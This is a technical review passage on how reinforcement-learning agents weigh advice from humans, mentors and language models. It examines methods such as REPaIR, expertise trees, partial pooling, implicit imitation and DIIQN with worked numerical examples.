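In the part of the sorting study where the 28 participants were not told the results, they made most of their mistakes on questions about boxes. They still answered these slightly faster than questions about reaching and grasping (a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81), because they believed that colour decided the box and had no reason to hesitate. Once they were told after each episode whether the robot had sorted the object correctly, they answered questions about boxes more slowly than the others.

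In another part of the study, participants did hesitate more when their advice was risky. They knew that weight mattered but not where "light" ended and "heavy" began. They practised with objects full of feathers or stones, then encountered unfamiliar ones, such as objects containing both. Their median response time was 2.56 seconds for sorting unfamiliar objects, compared with 1.17 for sorting familiar ones and 1.27 for advice unrelated to sorting.

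The signal was weak, though. The median certainty score from response time was 0.83 for unfamiliar objects, which on its own would make the robot reject the advice only 17% of the time. That score is far above the simulated scores of 0 to 0.2 for wrong advice, although they are not directly comparable because some of the advice about unfamiliar objects was correct. Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and the researchers excluded seven bearded participants because the software read their faces poorly.

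Scherf, Gasche and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, asked 27 people which of two fruits was heavier or which of two images had more dots, and then how certain they were. A classifier that used only response time identified the uncertain answers with 71% accuracy. Adding the face, gaze, head movements and voice raised this to 73%, compared with 70% for human observers. With response time alone, accuracy was 89% for one participant and 63% for another, so a robot might need to adjust to each person. The classifier was also trained to predict how certain people say they are, so it may miss a demonstrator who is sincerely certain of something false.

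Even without behavioural cues, LUNAA learned faster than the schedule when it used the recorded advice from the colour-sorting tasks, even though it had failed with consistently wrong advice in the gridworld. This is probably because the robot could not see colour, so people who sorted by it seemed to contradict themselves and their consistency scores dropped. If every heavy object had been blue, those people would have given perfectly consistent advice, and the robot would have had to rely on reward. Reward is more informative here than in the gridworld because choosing a wrong box ends the episode, so the robot cannot recover by taking a detour.

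A learner can also use advice in a way that depends less on finding the errors. The learner in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026) uses a language model's advice to estimate which states are promising, but can still choose different actions. In small simulated grid worlds, it learned faster than an unaided agent even when the experimenters made the advice substantially worse.

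### Keep, invert or discard

Retrospective optimality comes from REPaIR (Kessler Faulkner et al., 2020), a method for correcting feedback that labels the agent's past actions "right" or "wrong". Persistent errors are easier to catch in these labels than in advice, because the agent can compare a label with the episode's reward before using it, but may have to follow bad advice to find out that it is bad.

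REPaIR rescales the best total reward for each labelled action to between 0 and 1, as LUNAA does. That number is the trust in a "right" label, and one minus that number is the trust in a "wrong" label. REPaIR keeps a label if its trust is above an upper threshold, switches it to the opposite label if its trust is below a lower threshold, and discards any label in between. Inversion suits labels because there are only two of them, whereas an agent that distrusts the advice "up" still has to choose among the other three moves.

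In the simulated test, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. The reward was -1 for each placement or removal, 100 for ending correctly and -10 for ending too early, so a perfect run totals 94. If a critic labels a placement in such a run "wrong", trust in that label is zero and REPaIR correctly inverts it.

The same calculation can also make the agent reverse a correct label. Suppose the agent puts an unneeded object in a bin, is told "wrong", takes the object out and finishes with a total of 92. If the best totals range from −10 to 94, the placement scores 0.98 and the correct label gets a trust of 0.02. If the lower threshold is 0.05, REPaIR inverts the label to "right". Many bad actions are merely wasteful, so they can occur in a high-scoring episode. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reason that an action in such an episode can't have been catastrophic,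 which doesn't rule out wasteful ones.

The experimenters combined REPaIR with Policy Shaping, which works like the Advise algorithm, and compared this combination with Policy Shaping alone at ten fixed levels of trust. They varied the share of states in which the critic's labels were correct but kept REPaIR's settings the same.

| States with correct labels | Fixed levels REPaIR beat | No significant difference | Fixed levels that beat REPaIR |
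|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 1 | 3 |

REPaIR's advantage was greatest when the critic was right in some states and wrong in others, but even then some fixed levels did better at 60% and 80%. A learner that knew the right level would often not need REPaIR. With perfect labels, REPaIR did worse than five of the ten fixed levels on one other base algorithm and six on another, and inverting correct labels may be part of the reason.

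The test on a physical robot was inconclusive. The robot learned to grasp a cup while a camera system labelled its moves, and the labels were unreliable in states where the arm blocked the camera's view. Policy Shaping scored 1,788 with REPaIR, compared with 1,680 and 1,027 at two fixed levels of trust, but with five runs per method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

### Grouping states together

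LUNAA and REPaIR keep a separate record for every state, so what they learn in one cell of a grid does not carry over to the next. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) points out the same weakness in agents that store advice state by state, which makes them poorly suited to large or continuous state spaces. For example, a robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so it may never reuse a record tied to one image.

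*Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2023) groups similar situations instead. In its example, a panel of doctors estimates how well each treatment would work for a patient. The learner sees the estimates, chooses a treatment and observes only the result of that choice. Nobody tells the learner that a cardiologist's estimates may deserve more weight when the symptoms involve the heart.

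An expertise tree starts with one rule for combining the advice in all cases. It then tests ways of splitting the cases into two groups, such as patients with and without heart symptoms, by training a separate rule for each group. If the two rules would have earned more reward than the single rule, the tree keeps the split and tests further splits within each group.

The tree estimates what a new rule would have earned by weighting each past reward. The weight is the probability that the new rule would have made the same choice, divided by the probability with which the learner made it. Suppose the learner chose a successful treatment with probability 0.25 and the new rule would choose it with probability 0.75. The success then counts three times, to make up for the learner choosing that treatment less often than the new rule would. These estimates vary a lot, and chance patterns can lead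 the tree to make useless splits.

Abels and colleagues tested the trees on simulated panels of 4 or 32 experts over 1,000 decisions. They divided the cases into as many as 64 regions, and in each region every expert was either honest or deliberately misleading. With more than one region, a simple learner that used the same weights everywhere failed to learn. The trees did better than both the simple learner and methods that consulted the most similar 1% or 10% of past cases. With a single region, the full tree did almost as well as the simple learner. A version that needed less computation but could not undo its divisions was affected more by chance patterns.

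The simulation favours local trust because an overall average reveals little about an expert who is honest in some regions and misleading in others. Real advisers provide a less extreme test. In *Wisdom from Diversity*, Abels and Lenaerts (2025) asked language models to judge whether news headlines were genuine or had been altered by swapping groups such as men and women, and compared their answers with earlier ones from people. Averaging the models' answers could make their biases worse. Using an expertise tree to set separate weights for headlines about age, gender and ethnicity improved accuracy and reduced bias, and mixed groups of people and models did better still. The models were more accurate individually, but the people made more varied mistakes. Local weights need that variety because they can't correct an error that every adviser makes.

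### The price of detail

Every division leaves the learner with fewer cases on each side. Abels and colleagues put the net gain from a division at

$$\Delta T - \left(\sqrt{\rho} + \sqrt{1-\rho} - 1\right) R(T)$$

where T is the number of decisions, Δ is the average improvement per decision that separate rules make possible, ρ is the share of cases on one side, and R(T) is the reward that a single learner loses while it is still learning. The formula assumes that this loss grows with the square root of T. A needless division into equal halves then increases the loss by 41%, and a needless division into 16 equal parts quadruples it.

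Suppose a single learner loses 50 units of reward over 1,000 decisions. Dividing the cases into halves adds 21 units to the loss, so if only one half benefits, it has to improve by more than 0.041 per decision. Splitting off a region with 10% of the cases adds only 13 units, but they have to be recovered over 100 decisions, so the improvement has to exceed 0.13 per decision. Rare situations therefore need a much larger improvement to justify separate treatment, unless the learner has a long time to use it. Over 10,000 decisions, the improvement required in the rare region falls to 0.042 per decision.

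Trust scores for single states are limited by the same shortage of data. In LUNAA, the first recommendation in a state has a consistency of 1 because it is the whole record. If the second recommendation differs, the consistency of both drops to 0. Estimating how often advice is correct also takes more cases than a robot usually gets. If half the objects in eight episodes are heavy, the robot hears only four recommendations about where to put heavy objects. An adviser who guesses between two boxes will get all four right one time in 16, and an adviser who is right 90% of the time will make at least one mistake about a third of the time.

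### Partial pooling

Statisticians have a standard compromise between one estimate for all states and a separate estimate for each. Partial pooling gives each state a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat p_s = \omega_s\,\bar p_s + (1-\omega_s)\,\bar p, \qquad \omega_s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_s}$$

p̄_s is the share of correct advice so far in state s, and p̄ is the average over all states. The variance τ² measures how much true reliability differs between states, and V_s measures how much p̄_s could be off by chance. As the record in a state grows, V_s shrinks and the estimate comes to depend mainly on p̄_s.

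The demonstrator with reliability 0.9 in nine states and 0.1 in a tenth, whose average of 0.82 was misleading, has a τ² of 0.058. If the noise is estimated from the same average, V is 0.148 after one recommendation and 0.074 after two. One wrong recommendation in the tenth state lowers the estimate there from 0.82 to 0.59, and a second lowers it to 0.46. With four actions to choose from, these estimates multiply the odds in favour of the advice by 4.3 and 2.6. A learner whose own evidence is 4 to 1 against the advice therefore starts rejecting it after two mistakes. In one of the nine reliable states, four correct recommendations give an estimate of 0.93, whereas the local record alone would give 1.

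With this formula, the learner reacts too slowly when bad states are rare. If only one state in a hundred is bad, τ² drops to 0.0063, and the learner needs nine wrong recommendations in a row to reject the advice. A learner that knew there were only two types of state, with reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, would need only two wrong recommendations, because two straight mistakes are 81 times as likely in a bad state as in a good one. Asmar and Kochenderfer also use Bayesian inference over types, but their types describe the adviser, and the agent tracks them as part of its beliefs about its situation.

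Pooling also assigns the average reliability to states where the learner has no record, so the sorting robot would extend its trust from grasping to boxes. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, an agent delegates two kinds of jobs, and the outcomes for one kind are no evidence about the partner's performance on the other, so the agent should not pool them. To tell this case from one where reliability does carry over, a learner has to know something about the task or test the advice in both kinds of state.

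Tests of partial pooling on human judgements are encouraging, although they deal with differences between people. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) modelled how 1,394 people used a scale from 0 to 100 to score a language model's answers. A single fit for everyone had a typical error of 25.5 points on new scores. A separate fit for each person reduced it to 23.7, and partial pooling to 23.3. Most of the improvement came from treating people separately, but partial pooling still beat the separate fits for 77% of them. *E³mo-Bench* (2026) estimates a separate reliability for each annotator on each kind of emotional judgement, and steadies these estimates with a Beta prior, which works like the imaginary answers in CLUE.

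### Does choosing state by state pay?

A learner can limit its requests for advice to the states where it expects to benefit. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a learner that predicts the possible answers and asks only if they seem useful enough to justify the request. It then uses another check to decide whether to carry out the answer. The advisers were small language models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the tasks came from BabyAI, a simulated world of simple instructions.

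Asking in every state made the learner worse than never asking, because bad recommendations overrode its improving policy. Selective asking helped in one of the two tasks. In that task, it raised the average return by about 0.03 with either adviser and cut requests from roughly 3,400 to about 80.

Shihab and colleagues then gave simpler methods the same number of requests. Their learner beat random timing in only one of four comparisons, and it never did significantly better than using its requests early. Turning off the check on individual answers made no measurable difference either. In these tasks, the benefit came from asking rarely, and choosing the states carefully had no detectable advantage over asking early.

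## What do training counts say about whom to trust?

A new learner has the most to gain from guidance but is in the worst position to judge it. A learner can track how new it is with little computation by keeping a training count, the number of times it has visited a state or updated its estimates there. Researchers have used such counts to decide how much a demonstrator should influence the learner, but they disagree about what to do when the count is low. Some have the learner rely on the demonstrator until it has enough experience of its own, while others limit the demonstrator's influence until then.

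### Comparing two records

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, Price and Boutilier (2003) studied a learner that watches a more experienced agent, the mentor, move through the same environment. The learner sees where the mentor goes but not which action took it there, and assumes one of its own actions would have the same effect. It knows its own reward function, so it can work out what the mentor's moves would be worth to it, even if the mentor has different goals.

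The learner keeps two records for each state: where its own actions have led, and where the mentor has gone next. Each record yields estimated probabilities for the next state, and so an estimated value:

$$V_o(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_t \Pr\nolimits_o(t \mid s, a^*)\,V(t), \qquad V_m(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_t \Pr\nolimits_m(t \mid s)\,V(t)$$

V_o comes from the learner's record of its best-looking action, a*, and V_m comes from the learner's record of the mentor. R(s) is the reward in the state, and V(t) is the current estimate of the next state's value.

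A short record can produce a high value by chance, and a learner that always used the larger of the two values would sometimes rely on such a value. Price and Boutilier therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty, c standard deviations, from each value. The result serves as a lower bound on the value, and the learner uses the source with the higher bound.

The standard deviation comes from the counts. If a move has led to a particular next state α times and elsewhere β times, the variance of its estimated probability is

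$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}$$

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the current state gives no reward, and a move leads to a next state worth either 10 or 0. With c = 1, three possible records compare as follows.

| Record of reaching the good state | Estimated value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Learner, 3 times out of 4 | 6.75 | 5.01 |
| Mentor, 28 times out of 40 | 6.30 | 5.66 |
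| Learner, 30 times out of 40 | 6.75 | 6.14 |

After four moves, the learner uses the mentor's record, even though the mentor's estimated value is lower than its own. The bound only decides whose estimate to use, so the state gets the mentor's value of 6.30. By the time the learner has succeeded on 30 of 40 moves, it uses its own record. If its success rate stayed at three quarters throughout, it would switch after 12 moves, or after 28 with c = 5, a setting from the experiments. A stricter test keeps the learner on the mentor's record longer if that record is long.

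The counts have to include a few imaginary observations, like those CLUE gives each adviser. Without them, a mentor would have a variance of zero and a lower bound of 9 after the learner had seen it make a single good move.

The penalty is also flawed because Price and Boutilier add up the variances for the different next states as if their probabilities were independent, even though the probabilities must sum to 1. If the next states were worth 110 and 100 instead of 10 and 0, the difference between them would still be 10. The true standard deviation for the learner's four moves would still be about 1.7, but the formula would give 26. The test therefore favours the longer record more than it should when all the next states are valuable.

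With several mentors, the learner picks the one with the highest estimated value in the current state, then applies the test only to that mentor. Suppose the learner has reached the good state 30 times out of 40 and is watching two mentors. The first has reached it 4 times out of 5, for an estimate of 7.20 and a bound of 5.73. The second has reached it 77 times out of 100, for an estimate of 6.93 and a bound of 6.55. The learner picks the first mentor, rejects it because 5.73 is below the learner's own bound of 6.14, and never considers the second, which would have passed. Price and Boutilier recognize this problem but leave it unsolved for simplicity.

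### Trusting where the mentor goes

The mentor gives this learner only evidence about where moves lead. The learner judges the destinations by its own reward function, so it can learn from a mentor whose goals it doesn't share.

One test maze had a long, easy route to the goal and a short corridor lined with cells that sent the agent back to the start. The mentor used the corridor to travel between two other places. The learner and an unaided agent both found the long route first. The learner then discovered the shortcut from the mentor's record and almost doubled the rate at which it reached the goal. In *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, their first paper on the method, Price and Boutilier suggest that even a mentor who ends up somewhere terrible could be worth watching, though they did not test this.

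The gain can be large. In a maze of 25 by 25 cells with a 133-step solution, the learner had reliable values after about 20,000 steps, while the unaided agent needed about 200,000. The confidence test did not contribute significantly to that result, because the maze had no intermediate rewards that could lead the learner away from the solution.

Price and Boutilier designed a task that could mislead the learner, to see what the test contributes. The agent had to cross a 10-by-10 grid to earn a reward of 1. Four cells in the middle were worth 5 each, but they were walled in so that only a diagonal move could reach them, and no agent could move diagonally. The learner initially believed that any move might lead to any neighbouring cell, including diagonal ones. The mentor walked around the outside of the walls, so its record contained nothing to correct that belief.

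A rough calculation shows how the trap works. Suppose the learner starts with one imaginary observation for each of nine possible next cells (the eight neighbours and the current one). In a cell diagonally next to a prize, the estimated chance that the mentor's move reaches the prize stays at 1 in 9, because the mentor never visits that cell. With a discount of 0.9, and ignoring the other cells, that makes the mentor's unknown move worth 0.5. If the learner tries an action 91 times without moving diagonally, its estimate of the chance for that action falls to 1 in 100 and the action's estimated value to 0.045. Without a penalty for uncertainty, the learner continues to trust the mentor-based estimate of 0.5. Subtracting a penalty of five standard deviations lowers the mentor-based estimate to −1.74 and the learner's own to −0.18, so the learner trusts its own experience.

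In the experiment, the learner without the test consistently got stuck. The learner with the test built up false values at first, but these faded as it gained experience, and it consistently escaped. Averaged over ten runs, it did slightly worse than an agent with no mentor. The test made the mentor nearly harmless, which is the most it could have done with a useless one.

### When a long record misleads

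A count doesn't show whether the learner can copy a move. In another experiment, the mentor could go north, south, east or west, while the learner could go only north, south, north-east or south-west. The learner had excellent evidence that moving east led towards the goal, so it kept returning to states where it tried to move east and couldn't. In the long run it did worse than an agent without a mentor.

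Price and Boutilier's remedy is a feasibility test. In each state, the learner compares the mentor's transitions with those of its own actions. Once the mentor's transitions differ significantly from those of every action, the learner stops using the mentor's record in that state. With this test, the learner reached its best performance sooner than the unaided agent.

Dropping the mentor at that point can deprive the learner of good guidance. In a further test, the mentor crossed a river three cells wide to reach a goal with a reward of 1. Each step in the river carried a penalty of 0.2, and the learner could not copy the move that entered it. A learner with only the feasibility test gave up on the mentor, avoided the river, and so did not reach the goal. Another learner also searched a few steps around the blocked move for a way back to the mentor's path, and it found the goal after some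 losses. The unaided agent found the goal in one run out of ten.

The lower bound also accounts only for uncertainty about the next step. In the example with values of 10 and 0, the mentor's 40 moves give good evidence of how often it reaches the good state, but the figure of 10 may be a guess. Price and Boutilier note that the bound should ideally also include uncertainty about later states.

Another difficulty is that a learner may settle for the mentor's way of doing things without ever trying a better one. In theory, a learner that keeps exploring will end up with the same policy with or without a mentor, but in practice designers reduce exploration quickly so that the learner benefits from the mentor early. The risk is greater in tasks where the states in which the learner and the mentor should act differently are far from those in which they should act alike.

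Another weakness is that the test discards the losing record. If the learner knew which of its actions the mentor was using, it could add its own 3 out of 4 to the mentor's 28 out of 40. The pooled record of 31 out of 44 has a lower bound of 5.73, higher than either source alone. *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) replaces the either-or choice with a model that smoothly combines prior knowledge, the learner's own data and what it infers from watching experts.

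### A threshold for leaving the baseline

Research on safe policy improvement also uses counts to decide when to stop copying. The learner has a baseline policy and a fixed set of data from running it, and has to find a better policy without trying anything out. In each state, the algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) copies the baseline's probability for any action that is rare in the data, and gives the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.

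Suppose the baseline goes left 50% of the time, right 30% and up 20%, and the data contain 100, 5 and 80 examples of these moves. With a threshold of 20, the learner goes right 30% of the time, as the baseline does. The other 70% goes to left or up, whichever has the higher estimated value. A higher threshold is safer but leaves less room for improvement. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still use this rule.

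With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline, but this guarantee helps little if the baseline is wrong in some states. Suppose a demonstrator always puts heavy objects in the left box. The data then contain no examples of heavy objects going in the right box, so the learner treats that action as rare and copies the baseline's probability for it, which is zero. Even with plenty of data about heavy objects, the learner can't use it to correct the demonstrator's mistake.

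### Counting updates in a neural network

Price and Boutilier kept their records in tables with an entry for every state, which is impractical for a learner whose input comes from a camera or a game screen. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis adapted the idea to neural networks in Deep Implicit Imitation Q-Network (DIIQN). It extends DQN, a standard method in which a neural network estimates the Q-values and trains on random samples from a memory of recent moves.

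DIIQN starts with a set of transitions from an expert, each consisting of a state and the one that followed. The expert may be far from optimal. The actions are missing, so the learner begins by guessing them at random. Each time the learner makes a move, it compares that move with the expert's transitions. If the move is the closest match so far to one of them, the learner assigns its own action to that transition and stores the remaining distance as the inference error.

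The learner also finds the five expert states nearest to its current state, discards any that are not similar enough, and picks one of the rest at random. It stores the expert transition for that state in memory next to its own move. If no expert state is similar enough, it learns from its own move alone.

During training, DIIQN has to decide how much of each update should come from the expert. It starts with value disagreement, the difference between the learner's Q-values for the expert's action and for its own, and converts it into a number between 0 and 1:

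$$\Delta Q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\kappa\,[Q(s_e,\,a_e) - Q(s_e,\,a_a)]}}$$

Here s_e is the expert's state, a_e the expert's inferred action, a_a the learner's action, and κ sets how sharply the result responds to the difference. If the two actions look equally good, ΔQ is 0.5.

Early in training the Q-values are unreliable, so DIIQN multiplies ΔQ by a count weight:

$$w = \frac{\ln(1 + \min(c,\, c_{\max}))}{\ln(1 + c_{\max})}$$

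The count c rises when the learner trains on that expert state, or when the state is a close enough match but the learner happens to pick another. The maximum, c_max, was 150,000 in the main experiments. Because of the logarithm, the weight rises quickly at first and then slowly.

| Training updates | Count weight |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 |
| 150,000 | 1.00 |

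Finally, DIIQN caps the result according to how well it has inferred the expert's action. The cap is 1 minus the inference error as a share of the largest possible error. The expert's weight, Φ, and the combined loss are

$$\Phi = \min\left(\Delta Q \cdot w,\; 1 - \frac{\text{err}}{\text{err}_{\max}}\right), \qquad L = \Phi\,L_{\text{expert}} + (1-\Phi)\,L_{\text{own}}$$

Suppose the learner's Q-values are 6 for the expert's action and 4 for its own, and κ is 1. ΔQ is then 0.88. After 1,000 updates, the product is 0.51. If the inference error is a tenth of the maximum, the cap is 0.9 and has no effect, so about half of the update comes from the expert. After only 10 updates, the expert's share would be 0.18. If the inference error were 60% of the maximum, the cap would limit the share to 0.4, however long the learner had trained.

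ΔQ favors the expert less than it appears to. Once a learner has mostly stopped exploring, it nearly always takes the action with its own highest Q-value. The expert's action can't score higher than that in the same state with the same Q-values, so ΔQ can exceed 0.5 only if the learner was exploring when it acted, the expert's state differs somewhat from the learner's, or the learner's Q-values have changed since.

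### A borrowed reward

DIIQN updates the Q-value of the learner's own move much as in ordinary Q-learning. For the expert's move, the loss uses the expert's next state. The expert's transitions come without rewards, so DIIQN makes the questionable choice of substituting the reward from the learner's own move.

This does little harm if both moves would earn the same reward, as in a maze with a fixed penalty per step. Otherwise, it can do a lot of harm. Suppose the sorting robot drops a heavy object into the wrong box and gets −10, and the matching expert transition shows the object going into the right box. The expert's part of the update then pulls the Q-value of the correct drop towards −10. If the robot had been right and the expert wrong, the update would credit the wrong drop with the robot's reward. Price and Boutilier's learner avoids this problem because it has its reward function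 and can apply it to the states the mentor visits.

### What DIIQN achieved

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested DIIQN on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. The expert data came from several DQN agents whose training they had stopped early, so the experts were mediocre and varied. On four of the games, DIIQN's returns after 5 million steps were 24% to 130% higher than DQN's, with the settings common to both kept the same. On the fifth, Freeway, the two performed about equally because DQN could learn the game well without help.

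DIIQN also beat three methods that imitate observations without using the game's rewards. DIIQN far exceeded the expert's level, while none of the three exceeded it at all, as one would expect of pure imitation.

In Space Invaders, the expert's average score was 95. DIIQN reached 115 with 15,000 expert transitions, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. Similarity mattered about as much as quantity. When the learner accepted expert states that were only 85% similar to its own, it scored 126, compared with 186 at 97%. A single pixel can mark the player's position in this game, so two screens that look nearly alike may require different moves.

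The experiments provide much less evidence about the count weight, because no run removes it while leaving the rest of DIIQN in place. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis varied c_max and found that a maximum of 100,000 gave slightly higher final scores than 150,000 or 225,000, but with much more variation between runs. They attribute the variation to trusting the Q-values too early and recommend the higher settings.

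That explanation does not fit the formula well. After 1,000 updates, the count weight is 0.60 with a maximum of 100,000 and 0.56 with a maximum of 225,000. For any count up to 100,000, the two weights differ by less than 7%. Such a small change probably would not make training much less stable, and with ten runs per setting, some of the difference in results may be due to chance.

Most expert states probably never come near the maximum. The learner trains on 32 samples at each of the 5 million steps, or 160 million in all. Even if every sample raised the counts of five expert states, the average count for 100,000 expert transitions would be 8,000, which gives a weight of 0.75. At most about one expert state in twenty could then reach a count of 150,000.

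The expert's actual influence rose steeply over the first 1.5 million steps in Space Invaders, stayed level for about another million, and then declined to nearly zero by the end. The decline makes sense, since the learner had overtaken the expert. The slow rise is harder to defend, because the expert did not have its full influence until almost a third of the way through training. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis acknowledge that DIIQN underuses guidance early on, and they present the delay as a trade-off for reliable estimates.

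An extension, HA-DIIQN, deals with experts whose moves the learner can't copy. Like Price and Boutilier's method, it looks for a short detour back to the expert's path. In a maze where the expert and the learner had only some actions in common, HA-DIIQN reached optimal performance after 43,000 steps, compared with 90,000 for DIIQN and 121,000 for DQN. A large inference error can mean either that the learner can't make a move or that it hasn't tried anything similar yet. HA-DIIQN labels the move impossible in both cases, though the label can change as the learner explores.

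### Why a low count leads to opposite rules

The same inexperience can make a learner rely on its teacher under one method and mostly ignore it under another. Suppose a learner has been in a state only four times. Price and Boutilier's test penalizes its short record heavily, so the learner relies on a mentor with 40 recorded moves. Under DIIQN, four visits might produce about 130 updates, for a count weight of 0.41. If the network can't yet tell the two actions apart, ΔQ is 0.5 and the expert's share of the update is 0.2.

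Price and Boutilier keep one count for the learner and one for the mentor, and both measure how well the learner knows where a move leads. If the mentor's record is longer, it is better evidence of where the move leads. DIIQN's count instead measures how far the learner can rely on its own comparison between the expert's action and its own. That count contains no information about the expert, so an expert who made the same move a hundred times in a state gets no more credit than one who made it once.

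Much of the difference comes from what each learner knows about rewards. Price and Boutilier's learner can rely on the mentor early because it can already tell whether the mentor's destinations are worth reaching. DIIQN's learner sees where the expert went but has to learn from its own experience whether going there was good. It has more reason to be careful, particularly as the expert may be mediocre and the inferred action may be wrong.

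Even so, a poor judge should give little weight to its own verdict, which is different from ruling against the expert. DIIQN multiplies the verdict by the count weight, so an untrained learner gives the expert a weight near zero, just as a well-trained learner would if it had found the expert's action to be bad. The learner could instead fall back on some initial level of trust, T:

$$\Phi = w\,\Delta Q + (1-w)\,T$$

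With w = 0.2, ΔQ = 0.88 and T = 0.8, this gives the expert a weight of 0.82, compared with 0.18 under DIIQN's rule. As w rises, the learner's own comparison gradually replaces T. The rule works like partial pooling, with T in place of the overall average. Someone has to choose T, though, and a high value would harm learning if the expert were bad. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis did not test such a rule.

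Each existing rule suits a different situation. Price and Boutilier's works best when the learner knows its rewards and can copy the mentor's moves. When it can't copy them, a long record of those moves makes things worse. DIIQN's rule holds back guidance when the learner needs it most, which is safer if the expert is bad but wasteful if the expert is good. The sorting robot's self-confidence grows with experience, following the same logic as Price and Boutilier's test, but the robot has no record of the person's moves to compare it with. A robot that has just started therefore has only its trust in the person to protect it from bad advice.

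### Why a high count can go with a bad estimate

The variance formula in Price and Boutilier's test assumes that each count is a new observation. If the environment doesn't change, 40 moves contain more information than four. But DIIQN counts training updates, and many of those reuse the same observation. Its memory holds the last 200,000 moves, and the learner draws 32 of them at every step. An average move is therefore drawn about 32 times before it drops out, so a thousand updates may come from only about 30 real moves.

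*Learning with Confidence* (2025) treats the number of training steps on an example as a measure of the learner's confidence in it, from none at zero steps to complete confidence after infinitely many. Repeating an example in the dataset increases confidence in the same way. The number shows how firmly the learner has committed to an observation, which may have been a fluke.

Suppose the sorting robot's weight sensor is broken, so that the left box is correct for half of the objects it picks up. The true average reward for a drop there is zero. The robot makes one lucky drop, earns 10 and replays that memory 30 times. With a learning rate of 0.1, its Q-value rises from 0 to 9.6. Thirty separate drops would have moved the estimate up and down around zero. However many drops the robot made, its estimate would still typically be off by about 2.3, because a fixed learning rate always gives the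 latest results the same weight.

If the learner has the wrong value for the next state, every update passes that error back to the current state, and more updates only bring the estimate closer to the wrong value. In a neural network, training on one state also changes the estimates for others, so a state's value can get worse while its training count stays the same.

DIIQN's counter is also limited because it doesn't distinguish between actions in a state, and the learner has to compare two of them. The count can be high even if the learner has never taken the expert's action there. The learner's Q-value for that action may then come from the expert's part of the loss, which uses borrowed rewards, or from what the network has generalized from elsewhere. Price and Boutilier keep a separate count for each action, so an action the learner hasn't tried has a low count and gets a large penalty.

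Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis suggest adding random network distillation, a novelty measure that trains one network to predict the output of another, randomly initialized network and treats large errors as a sign of unfamiliar states. The learner would not need to count, but it would still be measuring familiarity with a state. If a robot had dropped a thousand heavy objects into the left box, the state would register as familiar even if the robot had learned nothing about the right box.

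## What does disagreement say about whom to trust?

Comparing answers can give a learner more specific evidence than a training count. Suppose the sorting robot is holding a heavy object and a person recommends the left box. The robot's Q-values may favour the right box, which is a value disagreement. If the robot keeps ten separately trained copies of its value network, the copies may differ about what the left box is worth, which is ensemble disagreement. A second person may recommend the right box, which is disagreement between demonstrators.

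These signals are easy to confuse because each can be a reason to doubt the advice. A value disagreement shows that either the robot or the person is wrong, but not which. Ensemble disagreement shows that the robot's data don't settle what an action is worth, but contains no information about the person. If two people recommend different boxes and only one box is right, the robot knows that one person is wrong before it tries either box, but it still has to find out who.

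### Copying only what looks better

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, use value disagreement to decide which demonstrations to copy. Their learner has a critic, which is a network that estimates Q-values, and an actor, which is a network that chooses actions. Part of the actor's training loss rewards copying:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\left[\,Q(s_i, a_i) > Q(s_i, \pi(s_i))\,\right]$$

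The squared term is the distance between the actor's action and the demonstrator's. The last factor, the Q-filter, is 1 if the critic rates the demonstrator's action higher and 0 otherwise. If the critic rates the actor's action 4, a demonstrated action rated 4.1 counts as much as one rated 40, and one rated 3.9 doesn't count.

Nair and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using 100 demonstrations that a person recorded in virtual reality. The demonstrations included rewards, so the critic could learn from them too, whereas DIIQN has to borrow rewards. When the only reward was for a finished tower of three blocks, the learner succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 1% for pure cloning and 0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Most of the gain came from copying rather than filtering. Without the copying term, learning took about twice as long with three blocks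 and failed completely with taller towers. Without the filter, learning was slower with three blocks, but the results for taller towers were mixed.

DIIQN's learner mostly takes the action to which it assigns the highest Q-value. An actor that sets continuous motor commands, however, improves gradually and lags behind its critic, so the critic can rate a demonstrated action above the actor's own.

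But the comparison is only as reliable as the critic's estimates. Suppose the demonstrator's action is really worth 6 and the actor's is worth 4, but early in training each estimate is typically off by 4. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the filter rejects the better action 36% of the time. The errors probably favour the actor, too, because training pushes it towards actions the critic overrates. When Nair and colleagues trained an actor by cloning and then switched to reinforcement learning, the untrained critic wiped out what the actor had learned in the first round of training.

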